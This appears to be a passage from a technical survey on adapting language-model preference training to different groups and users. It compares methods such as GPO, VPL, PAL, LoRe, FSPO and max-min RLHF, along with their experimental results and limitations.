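| Steered prompt | Names the group in the prompt | Some gain, slightly smaller for Alpaca than for Llama2 on the US survey |
| Few-shot prompt | Lists the context examples in the prompt | Worse than the unprompted model on the US survey |
| Fine-tuning per group | Trains the language model on answers drawn from the group's shares | Better than the prompting methods |
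| Reward model per group | Adds a scoring layer and trains it to predict the shares | Worse than fine-tuning per group |
| In-context fine-tuning | Trains the language model on many groups to make use of few-shot prompts | Second to GPO on the US survey |

GPO had the highest average score on both surveys. It beat in-context fine-tuning by 7.1% on the US groups and the next best method by 8.4% on the countries, averaged over both base models and all three splits. In-context fine-tuning took about 4.7 times as long to train on the same type of graphics processor, because it updates a language model with billions of weights, while GPO trains a module with only six layers.

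Training on more groups seemed to help in the US. With Alpaca, GPO scored 0.920 after meta-training on 40% of the groups, 0.926 on 60% and 0.946 on 80%. But each split left different groups for testing, so part of the rise may come from an easier test.

Zhao and colleagues also varied the number of examples for one country, Nigeria. GPO improved with fewer than ten examples. Few-shot prompting levelled off and varied more between runs, while fine-tuning and reward models for Nigeria alone improved slowly.

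The last experiment treated each person as a group of one. From each of 15 surveys on different topics, the researchers took 100 people and their answers to 30 questions. For each person, 12 answers served as context and 18 as the test. They trained on 40% of the people and tested on the other 60%, and GPO was the most accurate method across the 15 topics. Each context example in this experiment was a single answer from one person. The context and test answers always came from the same topic, so the experiment didn't test whether someone's views on guns help to predict their views on privacy.

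### Why prompting and per-group reward models did badly

The few-shot prompt listed each context question with percentages, such as 25% for A, 35% for B and 40% for C, followed by an instruction to pick one option for a new question as if the model belonged to the group. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the base models were trained on little text in this format. The task is also awkward because the examples are distributions while the requested answer is a single letter. The researchers read the predicted shares from the probabilities the model assigned to the answer letters, but models tuned on human feedback often assign nearly all the probability to one answer.

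Both base models date from 2023 and are far weaker than current ones. Their short context windows also limited the number of examples in the prompt. The poor result for few-shot prompting may therefore not hold for a current model, which can use hundreds of examples in its prompt and follow more complicated instructions.

The per-group reward models had a different problem. Each had only about 60 numbers to learn from, one for each of the four options in 15 questions. Zhao and colleagues trained them with low-rank adapters, but even these have tens of thousands of parameters for each weight matrix. A model that flexible can fit 60 numbers almost perfectly without finding a pattern that carries over to other questions, and the researchers suggest that this overfitting explains the low scores. The reward models also had to learn both how to turn text into an opinion score and where the group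 stands from the same 60 numbers. GPO learns how to turn text into an opinion score during meta-training on other groups, so it needs the new group's examples only to learn where that group stands.

Some of the comparisons are uneven because the prompts and the per-group models used only the new group's 15 or 20 examples, while GPO had also trained on full survey results from other groups. In-context fine-tuning is the only baseline that also used those results, so GPO's 7.1% lead over it on the US survey is the fairest measure of what GPO's design adds.

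### How far the survey results go

None of the seven baselines predicts the average answer of the training groups. This is a serious gap, because all the groups answered the same surveys and Zhao and colleagues don't mention holding any questions back from meta-training. The module could have trained on other groups' answers to the question it later had to predict. If in most groups about 70% of people choose option A, guessing 70% for a new group will often be close. The climate example suggests that GPO does more than predict the average, but a few examples can't show how much more.

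The US groups also overlap. A respondent can be Republican, male, white and Protestant, so even if Republicans are left out as a group, their answers still count towards the shares for men, white people and Protestants. The countries don't overlap, so they are the stricter test of adaptation to new people.

The surveys limit the results in other ways. All the questions were multiple-choice, so the experiments do not show how well the module would predict preferences between free-form replies. All the text was in English, even for Japan and Egypt, and Zhao and colleagues note that the language could affect how well a model matches a group. They also acknowledge that survey samples may not represent the whole group.

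GPO learns harmful preferences just as it learns any others, so a developer who uses the module as the only reward model would have no separate check on harmful responses. Zhao and colleagues leave the question of how group adaptation affects harmlessness and helpfulness to future research.

The context examples were also drawn at random from the group's answers. Choosing the questions actively could make the same number of examples more informative. The module's architecture could help with that choice, because in Nguyen and Grover's version each prediction has a mean and a standard deviation, and the standard deviation shows which predictions are least certain.

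GPO therefore suits a developer who already has many groups' answers to a common set of questions and wants to predict a new group's missing answers. The original experiments provide much weaker evidence for using it on new questions or free text.

### PluralLLM: training without pooling the data

Meta-training needs data from many groups in one place. Some groups may not want to share their data, or privacy law may forbid it. In *PluralLLM*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) trained GPO's module with federated learning, which lets groups keep their data and share only model weights.

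Each group has its own copy of the module and trains it on its own answers. It then sends the updated weights to a central server, which averages them, giving groups with more data more weight:

θ_new = Σ p_g × θ_g, summed over all training groups g

Here θ_g is the set of weights from group g, and p_g is that group's share of all the training data. The server sends the average back and the next round begins. After training, a new group can use the module with a few context examples, as in GPO.

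Srewa and colleagues compared this federated version with ordinary, centralised GPO training, using Alpaca-7B embeddings and the same countries as Zhao and colleagues. They trained on 60% of the countries, tested on the rest, and averaged four runs. The federated version came close to its final loss after 634 rounds, while the centralised version needed 1,180 passes through the data. They describe the federated version as 46% faster. Its alignment score on the test countries was also about 4% higher.

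Both gains need qualifying because each group made six training passes over its own data in every federated round. The 634 rounds therefore meant 3,804 passes per group, more than three times as many as in the centralised version. The groups can train in parallel, which may still save time, but total computation increased. The extra passes may also explain part of the higher score, so it is safer to conclude only that keeping the data separate did not visibly reduce accuracy.

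Both methods had similarly even scores across countries, with a fairness index close to 1. The index is 1 / (1 + v²), where v is the standard deviation of the groups' scores divided by their mean. It can be close to 1 even when one group is clearly worse off. For example, two groups with alignment scores of 0.9 and 0.7 would get an index of about 0.98.

PluralLLM protects groups from the server and from each other, but not members from their own group, because someone in each group still has to collect and combine the members' answers. Srewa and colleagues also note that an attacker may be able to infer sensitive information from shared weights, but they did not test how much could be inferred from the module's weights.

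The same team then used the module to train a policy, which the original GPO experiments had not done. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) used frozen PluralLLM modules as reward models for PPO on Gemma-2B-it, a small Google model. The policy wrote out an estimated share for each survey option. After PPO, its average distance from the groups' predicted shares was about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 after fine-tuning on the average group's preferences.

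Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) repeated the approach in *APPA* with three small models and both surveys. On the country data, average similarity to the predicted shares was 0.82 to 0.86, compared with 0.73 to 0.79 after fine-tuning on the most common answers.

These results show that the module's scores can be used to train a policy. However, both studies measured success against the module's predictions instead of the real survey results. If the module wrongly predicts that 60% of Nigerians prefer an option that only 40% chose, a policy that answers 60% gets a perfect score. Both studies also trained one shared policy as a compromise between all the groups, so they didn't test adaptation to a new group. The policy answered multiple-choice questions, and Srewa and colleagues leave long-form text to future work.

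### Extending the idea to free text

To use GPO on real conversations, a developer has to replace poll shares with comparisons between responses. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) did this in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* to use GPO as a baseline. They embedded the conversation and both candidate responses as one input, and trained the module to predict a score of 0 if the user preferred the first response and 1 if the user preferred the second. The rest of the design stayed much the same. On real conversations, the module picked the preferred response only 54% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

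In this format, swapping the two responses produces a different embedding, and nothing guarantees that the prediction will reverse. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) avoids this problem by subtracting one response's features from the other's, so that swapping the responses only flips the sign of the input. A single-layer transformer then infers a person's preferences from a set of these differences. The design is deliberately simple to make its behaviour easier to analyse mathematically.

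*Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues, 2024) scores each response separately and puts the two scores into the Bradley-Terry formula, which also treats both orders of the responses consistently. A small network turns each of a user's past comparisons into a vector, and a second network turns the average of these vectors into a description of the user. The reward for a response depends on both the response and this description. On synthetic data, the model was right 75% of the time with no examples, 88% with three and 97% with ten. That task was much easier than real chat, since there were only two types of user and each option was a number between 0 and 1.

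Kobalczyk and colleagues also built a version that changes what the language model writes. A network uses the user's comparisons to compute multipliers, rather than a reward, and these scale the language model's internal values. DPO trains the network and the language model together. A new user's examples then adjust the policy directly, without best-of-n sampling or a separate round of PPO. However, the developer has to train the language model as well, which GPO leaves unchanged.

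## Other ways to adapt a shared model from a few examples

Group Preference Optimization learns from many groups in advance, so a new group has to supply only a few context examples. Several other methods also learn from many users first and then need only a few examples from a new user. They differ in what all users share, what is specific to each user, and what a developer has to compute for each new user.

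Most of these methods were designed for individuals. A developer can apply them to a group by treating it as one user and combining its members' comparisons. This works if the members mostly agree, but otherwise the method averages over their differences, as a pooled model does. Alternatively, the developer can adapt the model to each member separately and then decide how to combine the results.

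### A vector inferred from comparisons

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) introduced Variational Preference Learning (VPL) in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*. VPL represents each user by a latent vector z, a list of unobserved numbers that the model infers from the user's choices. All users share an encoder, which turns a user's comparisons into a probability distribution over z, and a reward model, which scores each response given z.

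Training maximises

E[ log P(choice | A, B, z) ] − KL( q(z | the user's comparisons) ‖ p(z) )

The first term uses the Bradley-Terry formula with scores that depend on z, so it is high when the inferred vector helps predict the user's choices. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the encoder's distribution q and a fixed prior p. Without this penalty, the encoder could give every training user an arbitrary vector, and a new user's comparisons might produce a vector unlike any the reward model was trained on. The expression is a lower bound on the log-probability of the choices, which is too hard to compute exactly because it requires averaging over every possible z.

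Adapting to a new user takes one pass through the encoder and changes no weights. To make the encoder reliable on larger datasets, Poddar and colleagues repeated each training comparison four or eight times, each time with a different set of the same user's other comparisons as context.

The researchers tested VPL on simulated users built from UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores responses for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. One type of user always chose the more helpful response and the other always chose the more honest one. The researchers kept only pairs on which the two types disagreed. With Llama2-7B, VPL predicted 76% of choices correctly, compared with 47% for a pooled model. With the older GPT-2, VPL's accuracy was 75% for two types of user but only 61% for four.

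Each simulated new user answered two to eight questions from a fixed list and belonged to a type included in the training data. The test therefore shows that VPL can recognise a known type, which is easier than adapting to someone with new preferences. VPL still beat the pooled model when a quarter of a user's answers were flipped at random.

Because the encoder outputs a distribution, it also provides a measure of uncertainty about a user. An active variant of VPL uses this to compare possible sets of questions for a new user and pick the set whose answers should reveal the most about z. A pair that every type of user would judge the same way reveals nothing, so it ranks low. In simulated robot-control tasks, the active variant needed half as many questions for the same performance. Poddar and colleagues suggest that the approach could work for language models but did not test it on them.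 They also trained policies that use z, but only in simulated control tasks.

### Adapting the policy, and which comparisons help

The neural-process method of Kobalczyk and colleagues can adapt either a reward model or a policy. It works much like VPL, but its basic version infers a single vector instead of a distribution.

On UltraFeedback pairs where users who prioritised helpfulness disagreed with users who prioritised honesty, a reward model trained on both groups' pooled data was right only 50% of the time. With ten context examples, the adapted reward model nearly matched separate models trained on each group. The policy version, built on the small model Gemma-2B, also improved with more examples. However, Kobalczyk and colleagues measured whether the policy favoured the response the user had chosen and did not evaluate the text it generated.

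They also worked out how much a comparison can reveal. Suppose half of all users always pick the more helpful response and half the more honest one. If one response is better on both counts, both types pick it, and the choice doesn't help to tell them apart. After one comparison, even the best possible guess about a user's type is wrong with probability

error = 1/4 + arcsin(ρ) / 2π

where ρ is the correlation between the helpfulness and honesty of responses. The error is 0 when ρ is −1, 25% when it is 0, and 50% when it is 1. At a correlation of 0.7, only about a quarter of random pairs divide the two types, and the error is 37%.

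More comparisons help because a single pair that divides the types is enough to identify a person's type. With ten random pairs at that correlation, the chance that none divides the types is about 0.75¹⁰, or 6%, and the error falls to about 3%. Real people are less consistent than these simulated ones, so they would need to answer more comparisons.

Pairs on which all users agree also weaken the training data. When Kobalczyk and colleagues trained a model on data in which the two types of user disagreed on only half the pairs, it adapted much less well than models trained on data in which they disagreed on 75% or 100%. A developer therefore needs informative comparisons from the original users as well as from the new user.

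### A mixture of prototypes

VPL has to locate each user in a space with hundreds of dimensions. PAL, short for pluralistic alignment, narrows the search by placing each user among a few learned prototypes. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, start from the ideal point model, an idea from psychology. Each person has an ideal point in a space of options and tends to prefer whichever option lies closer to it. With K prototype points p, a user's ideal point is

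a = w₁p₁ + … + w_K p_K

where the weights w are zero or more and add up to 1.

Suppose only length matters, and the two prototypes are answers of 100 and 500 words. A user with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 has an ideal length of 200 words, so they would prefer a 250-word answer to a 100-word one. In practice, a small network learns the space from text embeddings, and its dimensions have no names. A second version of PAL lets the ideal point depend on the prompt, so the same person can want a short answer about the weather and a long one about a diagnosis.

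In PAL, users share the network and the prototypes, but each user has their own K weights. For a new user, the developer fits only these weights to the user's comparisons and keeps everything else fixed. Before the new user has made any comparisons, PAL can use the average of the known users' weights.

Choosing K, the number of prototypes, is a trade-off. In a test with simulated users who had interests such as art or mathematics, accuracy approached 100% when K matched the real number of interests and each training user had answered enough questions. But with a larger K, newcomers had to answer more questions because there were more weights to fit.

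PAL's results on real preferences were much weaker. Chen and colleagues added colour filters to images to create two kinds of taste, and on these images PAL reached 95.2% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a pooled model. On real people's judgements of summaries of Reddit posts, modelling different types of people barely improved accuracy, which was 59.3% with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten.

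Chen and colleagues blame the way such data are collected. The summary project gave its labellers strict criteria and kept only those who agreed well enough with the researchers. Labellers for a similar image dataset also had criteria to apply, and agreement was 94% on pairs that several people judged. If the instructions remove disagreement, no adaptation method can recover it. A developer who wants to learn what a group likes should ask its members for their own preferences rather than have them apply a rubric.

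### A weighted sum of shared rewards

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, attach the weights to reward functions instead of ideal points. A user's reward for response y to prompt x is

r(x, y) = w₁R₁(x, y) + … + w_B R_B(x, y)

All users share the B reward functions, called reward bases, and each user has B weights, which again are nonnegative and add up to 1. In the experiments, each basis was a single linear layer on top of the embeddings from a frozen reward model. Bose and colleagues jointly learned the bases and the training users' weights using the Bradley-Terry loss, and chose B, between 2 and 50, by testing on held-out data. The prompt-dependent version of PAL is a special case of this formula.

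For a newcomer, the developer freezes the bases and finds the weights that best explain the newcomer's comparisons. Suppose there are two bases, and the first happens to favour detail and the second brevity. The newcomer makes three comparisons:

| Comparison | Newcomer picks | Lead of the chosen response on R₁ (detail) | Lead on R₂ (brevity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The more detailed response | 2 | −1 |
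| 2 | The more detailed response | 1 | −2 |
| 3 | The briefer response | −1 | 2 |

If w is the weight on detail, the weight on brevity is 1 − w. The reward gap in the first comparison is then 2w − (1 − w), or 3w − 1. The other two gaps are 3w − 2 and 2 − 3w. The total loss, which sums −log σ(gap) over the three comparisons, is 3.57 for w = 0, 1.92 for w = 0.5, 1.65 for w = 0.8 and 1.75 for w = 1. It is lowest at about w = 0.8, so the newcomer gets weights of 0.8 on detail and 0.2 on brevity. If a new response leads another by 1.5 on detail and trails it by 1 on brevity, the predicted gap is 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 1, and the newcomer should prefer the new response with probability 0.73.

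With only the first two comparisons, the best value would have been w = 1, which would mean the newcomer cared only about detail. A few choices that all favor the same quality can thus push the weights to an extreme. Reward factorization, a related method, therefore also selects which comparisons a newcomer should judge.

Bose and colleagues compared LoRe with a pooled model, VPL and PAL on users who had not taken part in training. The figures show how often each method predicted the preferred response:

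| Data | Comparisons per new user | Pooled | VPL | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users with very different tastes | 9 | 86.4% | 86.5% | 86.5% | 93.3% |
| Reddit summaries, real raters | 50 | 64.3% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 66.7% |
| PRISM, real users | About 4 | 61.0% | 58.2% | 59.0% | 71.0% |

LoRe did best in every test, but it had an advantage in the simulated one because each simulated user's preferences were a weighted sum of the scores from ten existing reward models, which is the structure LoRe assumes. On the summaries, it beat the pooled model by only 2.4 percentage points, while VPL and PAL did slightly worse than the pooled model. The ten-point gain on PRISM is surprisingly large for about four comparisons per person, given how little 50 comparisons helped on the summaries.

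With ten bases and 1,000 training users, LoRe has about 51,000 trainable parameters, while the versions of VPL and PAL that Bose and colleagues tested have about 2.4 million each. Each new user adds only ten more to LoRe.

Like GPO, LoRe produces scores, so a developer still needs a step such as best-of-n sampling to change what users read. Bose and colleagues also derive a version that would use a newcomer's weights to combine B policies instead of B reward functions, but they report no experiments with it. The developer would also have to train and store B language models.

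*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) uses reward bases to track changes in a society's values. New participants answer some of the original questions, and the developer fits their weights while keeping the bases fixed. Their personal reward models then form a jury that ranks candidate responses, and a voting rule picks the winner. This is one way to serve a divided group without first averaging its members' preferences.

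Freedman tested the idea only on simulated people with values from different centuries. She also let weights be negative, so that one person can dislike what another likes. The bases have no built-in meaning, so you can't tell what someone wants from their weights alone. Fixed bases may miss a new source of disagreement if the original participants all felt the same way about it.

### Training the language model to read past choices

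Few-shot preference optimization (FSPO) trains the language model itself to write for a user whose past choices appear in the prompt. In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) put some of a user's comparisons in the prompt, add a new question, and train the model to favour the response that the same user preferred. They repeat this across many users. All users share the model's weights, so the model needs no fitting for a new user, but every request has to include that user's examples.

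The best version uses a loss called IPO. Take the reward gap in the DPO formula without its factor β and call it h. Then

loss = ( h − 1/(2β) )²

DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap grows, while IPO's loss is lowest at a fixed gap and rises beyond it. The choice made little difference, with win rates of 82.6% for IPO and 81.3% for DPO in the main test.

The model can also write a short description of the user before it answers. A person can then read and check this description. Training the model to write it requires a correct description of each training user, which is easy to obtain only when the users are invented.

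Singh and colleagues did invent them, and generated more than a million comparisons. Their Roleplay dataset has 1,500 personas that vary in age, location and gender. To get responses that differed in substance, they had a language model list several viewpoints on a question and then write an answer from each one. If the question was how to learn to cook, the viewpoints might favor a video, a recipe book or a class. Another model then chose between responses on behalf of each persona, and the researchers dropped choices that changed when they swapped the order of the responses.

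Many personas were too vague to produce consistent choices. If a persona doesn't mention diet, the model might choose a vegan cake recipe in one comparison and a steakhouse in the next. The researchers had GPT-4o add missing details until the persona was specific enough to decide such cases. This reduced the entropy of repeated choices from 0.64 to 0.13, where 0 means always making the same choice and 0.69 means choosing between two options at random.

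The table shows how often an automated judge, which was given the persona, chose each method's answers over those of the unadapted Llama 3.2 3B. Neither the personas nor the questions had appeared in FSPO's training.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | 63.2% |
| VPL | 67.3% |
| Preference training without user information | 72.4% |
| FSPO | 82.6% |
| FSPO with a written description | 90.3% |
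| Unadapted model given the true persona | 90.9% |

Ordinary preference training beat both few-shot prompting and VPL, although it treated every persona the same. Much of FSPO's lead over the unadapted model may therefore come from generally better answers, with personalisation adding about ten points. In the last row, the untrained model did as well as the best trained one when given an accurate description of the user in its prompt, so a group that can describe what it wants may not need any adaptation method.

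Singh and colleagues then tested the Roleplay model on 50 real people. The participants first made some comparisons, which went into the prompt, and then chose between FSPO's answer and another model's on 11 new questions. They chose FSPO's answer 68.2% of the time against the unadapted model and 72.3% of the time against a model fine-tuned on the dataset's varied responses.

This is stronger evidence than the language tests of VPL, PAL and LoRe, because people judged newly written text. But the study left out the model with ordinary preference training, which was the best unpersonalised baseline in the simulation, so it is unclear how much of the win rate came from personalisation. The questions were also deliberately harmless, on subjects such as travel, where preferences are less sensitive than in religion or politics.

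### Working from descriptions

A developer can also obtain a written description without training the language model. SynthesizeMe, by Ryan and colleagues, starts from the 5 to 15 comparisons that a typical user has made. A language model guesses why the user made each choice, and the method keeps the explanations that help predict the user's other choices. The model then turns these explanations into a persona, and the method adds the most informative past comparisons. The resulting plain-text prompt is readable and also works with other models.

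Demographic Pluralism needs no preferences from the group at all. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) presented it in *Demographic Pluralism* in September 2026 as a way to predict how a country's population would answer a survey question. It uses existing language models and public population statistics, in three stages:

1. A language model decides whether education, religion or ethnicity matters for the question. Age and gender always count. The method lists every combination of the chosen attributes, estimates its share of the population, and has the model remove implausible combinations.
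2. For each remaining combination, the model writes a persona and several different viewpoints that such a person might hold.
3. The model predicts a distribution of answers for each viewpoint. The method averages these within each combination and then across combinations.

The population shares are rough because the method multiplies national figures as if the attributes were independent. If 20% of adults are under 30, half are women and 40% are Catholic, it estimates that Catholic women under 30 make up 4% of adults. The true figure is lower if young people are less likely to be Catholic.

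Wu and colleagues tested Demographic Pluralism on 28,763 country-question pairs from GlobalOpinionQA, using four open models of up to 14 billion parameters. Its average Jensen-Shannon distance from the real answers was 0.27 to 0.29, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 when the prompt named only the country. The main baseline, Modular Pluralism, averages predictions from models fine-tuned on text from different communities. Across this test and a separate one on health and environment questions, Demographic Pluralism's distance was 8.4% to 26.4% lower than that baseline's.

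Using several viewpoints per combination made a large difference. In a test on countries with detailed survey records, using only one raised the distance from 0.21 to 0.31. Averaging many predictions may account for some of the gain, because it spreads out the answers, which by itself improves scores for divided populations. The baselines did not include a uniform guess. Still, spreading is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because varied viewpoints without demographic details usually did worse.

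Real survey data can still help. Fine-tuning Mistral-7B on answers to other questions gave a distance of 0.22 on new questions, clearly better than the 0.29 from Demographic Pluralism. The same fine-tuning did worse than Demographic Pluralism on the other three models. On one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, it did worse than just naming the country in the prompt, so the training recipe probably didn't suit that model.

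Giving every combination equal weight worked slightly better overall than weighting by population, even though the method is meant to represent a population. Wu and colleagues found that predictions tended to be less accurate for the larger combinations, so equal weights reduced the influence of those predictions. They don't recommend equal weights as a general rule.

The method predicts survey answers and doesn't write replies for the group. It also relies on assumptions about people already built into language models, so it can repeat stereotypes, and its plausibility check may filter out real minorities. Wu and colleagues warn against using it in place of surveys or consultation. Its five attributes would be of little use for describing an online community whose members share a hobby.

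### Choosing a method

A developer should first compare a good description in the prompt with a pooled model, since both need few resources and did well in some of these tests. If neither is good enough, the choice of another method depends mainly on what data the developer already has and whether the method must change the text directly. The label counts below come from each method's own experiments and are not minimum requirements.

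| Method | Data needed before launch | Labels per new group or user | Computation per new group or user | Changes text directly? | Can a person read the representation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPO | Many groups' answers to shared questions | Answer shares for 15 to 20 questions | One pass through a small module | No | Only the examples |
| VPL | Several comparisons from each of many users | 2 to 8 comparisons | One pass through the encoder | Not in the language tests | No |
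| Neural processes | Several comparisons from each of many users | Up to 10 comparisons | One pass through the encoder | Yes, in the policy version | No |
| PAL | Comparisons from many users, preferably many per user | 1 to 1,000 answers tested; more prototypes need more | Fit one weight per prototype | No | Weights only; prototypes have no names |
| LoRe | Comparisons from many users, about 4 to 150 each | About 4 to 50 comparisons | Fit 2 to 50 weights | No | Weights only; bases have no names |
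| FSPO | Many users' comparisons, which can be synthetic | 4 or 8 comparisons in a test on reviews | No fitting, but a longer prompt every time | Yes | Yes, with the description step |
| Demographic Pluralism | Public population statistics | None | No training, but many model calls per question | No, it predicts survey answers | Yes |

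## Training one model to serve every group

Every adaptation method needs some information about the user or their group, such as a few comparisons, a country or a written description, but a provider may not have it. Visitors to a public website are often anonymous, a company may decide not to ask about religion or income, and a reply posted in a forum has to serve everyone who reads it. In these cases one model has to work for all the groups.

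Group labels can still help during training, because a developer may know each rater's group even if the users' groups will be unknown. Some methods that aim to treat every group fairly need labels only during training. Others also need labels when the model is in use, so those methods do not work for anonymous users.

### Why one reward model is not enough

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) argue that a single reward model can't represent groups with different preferences, however much feedback it trains on. In the earlier example, the majority (60% of raters) chose response X with probability 0.9 and the minority with probability 0.2. The pooled estimate of 0.62 is 0.28 too low for the majority and 0.42 too high for the minority. With two groups, each group's error is the difference between their probabilities, here 0.7, multiplied by the other group's share of the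 feedback.

Their proof turns this into a minimum distance between the pooled reward model's parameters and those that would fit a particular group:

distance ≥ ε(1 − η) / 4D

Here η is the group's share of the feedback, ε measures how much more distinctive its preferences are than those of other groups, and D limits the size of the numbers that represent a response. Small and unusual groups therefore get the worst fit. A second bound extends the result to the policy. The argument applies to a reward model that doesn't know who is asking, so it doesn't rule out a shared model that takes the group as an input.

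In an experiment that used GPT-4 to simulate the raters, a single reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's when the groups were equal in size. When the first group was ten times larger, the model predicted 72% of its choices but only 42% of the smaller group's, which is worse than guessing.

### Raising the lowest reward

Separate reward models avoid this error, but the developer still has to combine them into one policy. Chakraborty and colleagues do so by always improving the result for the group that is worst off:

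1. Train a reward model for each group. If the raters' groups are unknown, start with several reward models, assign each rater to the one that best predicts their choices, retrain each model on its assigned raters, and repeat.
2. Calculate the average reward that each group's model gives to the current policy's answers.
3. Take a PPO step that raises the reward of the group with the lowest average, then return to step 2.

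The finished policy needs no information about the user. In the GPT-4 simulation, step 1 sorted all the raters correctly after four rounds, though real people are unlikely to fall into such distinct groups.

The researchers tested the method on Tulu2-7B, an open model, with three pairs of simulated groups. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by the second group's preferences, chose the trained model's answers over the original model's.

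| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 60.0% | 56.0% | 55.6% |
| One reward, equal groups | 52.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| One reward, second group outnumbered 10 to 1 | 45.1% | 46.0% | 45.0% |

The max-min policy appears to have been trained on equal groups, so the middle row is the fairest comparison. In that row, the advantage is 2 to 8 percentage points, which could be due to chance with only 50 test prompts.

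The first group did about as well under max-min training as under the single reward, which suggests that the two groups' preferences were largely compatible. The same was true in a smaller test on film reviews, where 80% of simulated raters wanted positive text and 20% wanted short text. A policy trained on the pooled reward wrote positive but long reviews, while the max-min policy wrote reviews that were both positive and short.

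A less obvious problem with max-min training is that it compares one group's reward with another's. A group's choices depend only on the gaps between its scores, so adding a constant to all of its scores fits those choices equally well but can change which group looks worst off. In the earlier example, the majority prefers X by 2.20 and the minority prefers Y by 1.39. If each group's two scores average zero, the max-min policy writes X half the time. If each group's less preferred response scores zero, the policy writes X only 39% of the time. Nothing in the feedback shows which convention is right, so the developer has to choose one.

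### Helping small groups with shared data

A group with few raters also has little data for its own reward model. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) found that max-min training served a minority worse as its share of the data shrank. Its alternative trains one shared layer on everyone's comparisons and gives each group its own weights on that layer's outputs, much as LoRe does for individuals. If both groups like correct answers, the shared layer can learn to recognise them from the majority's data. The policy then trains on the lowest group reward, as in max-min training.

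The table shows how well the policies satisfied the minority in two simulated tests, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the film review test, the majority wanted short text and the minority wanted text that was mainly positive but also short. In the mathematics test, both groups gave some weight to correct answers, but the majority mostly wanted brevity and the minority mostly wanted detailed, step-by-step explanations.

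| Minority's share of the data | Reviews: max-min | Reviews: shared layer | Maths: max-min | Maths: shared layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | Not tested | Not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

A max-min policy trained on the true preferences scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on mathematics. The shared layer helped on reviews at every minority share of the data, but on mathematics separate reward models did better once the minority supplied 15%. Sharing a layer therefore seems most useful for very small groups, and a developer with more data should test both approaches.

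Mukherjee and colleagues also derive a limit on the error in each group's reward that shrinks as the whole dataset grows, regardless of the group's size. This seems too optimistic, because a group's weights can be learned only from its own comparisons, even though the shared layer can learn from everyone's. One comparison from a group isn't enough to estimate its weights accurately, even in a dataset of a million.

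### Group robust preference optimization

Ramesh and colleagues avoid separate reward models by building the worst-group objective into DPO. If L_g is the average DPO loss on group g's comparisons, ordinary training minimises the average over all comparisons, while their method minimises the largest L_g. Each group has a weight, the weights add up to 1, and training repeats three steps:

1. Draw a comparison and calculate its loss under the current policy.
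2. Multiply the weight of that comparison's group by exp(step size × loss), then rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Update the policy on the comparison, with a larger step if the group's weight is larger.

Suppose two groups have equal weights and losses of 0.4 and 0.7, and the step size is 1. Updating both at once multiplies the weights by exp(0.4) = 1.49 and exp(0.7) = 2.01. After rescaling to sum to 1, the weights are 0.43 and 0.57. If the losses stayed the same, another round would give 0.35 and 0.65, so a group that keeps doing badly gains influence over the policy. The full algorithm also scales up the updates from smaller groups, because it draws their comparisons less often.

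Focusing only on the worst group can make the average result much worse. A variant therefore minimises a mixture of the two:

loss = (1 − χ) × average group loss + χ × largest group loss

Setting χ = 0 gives the plain average over groups, and χ = 1 gives the fully robust version. In the example above, χ = 0.5 gives 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.625. Each of the two groups then gets at least a quarter of the total weight, however low its loss. Ramesh and colleagues leave the choice of χ to future work.

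The first tests of the method used artificial data with two groups and 300 comparisons. When the groups differed only in size (20% and 80%), giving more weight to the smaller group's comparisons worked almost as well as the robust method. When the groups were equal in size but one was harder to learn, this reweighting had no effect, and the robust method had a lower worst-group loss. In some of these tests, however, the robust version of IPO chose worse responses than ordinary IPO despite its lower loss.

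The test on real opinions used Gemma-2B and GlobalOpinionQA questions from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 questions per country. Each comparison paired a country's most common answer with another option chosen at random. Over five runs, robust IPO had a lower loss and higher accuracy than ordinary IPO for the country with the worst results, and it narrowed the gap between countries. Robust IPO gave more weight to the two countries the model had predicted worst before preference training. The test set contained only a tenth of the questions, about 31 for China and 71 for Japan, so a few answers could noticeably change a country's accuracy.

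These prompts named the country, so the test doesn't show how the method works for users whose group is unknown. A developer could use the labels only to set the weights and leave them out of the prompts. But if two groups then always made opposite choices on the same prompts, the larger of their losses could not fall below ln 2, or about 0.69. A policy reaches that value by favouring neither response.

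Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their method offers little advantage when groups have similar amounts of data and are equally hard to learn.

### What each group can be promised

Minimising the largest loss protects only the group with that loss. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that any other group can still be far from its best achievable result. Suppose one group's members split 65 to 35 on every comparison and another's split 90 to 10. With perfect predictions, the first group's loss would still be 0.65, while the second's would be 0.33. The robust objective allows the second group a loss of up to 0.65, about twice the lowest it could reach.

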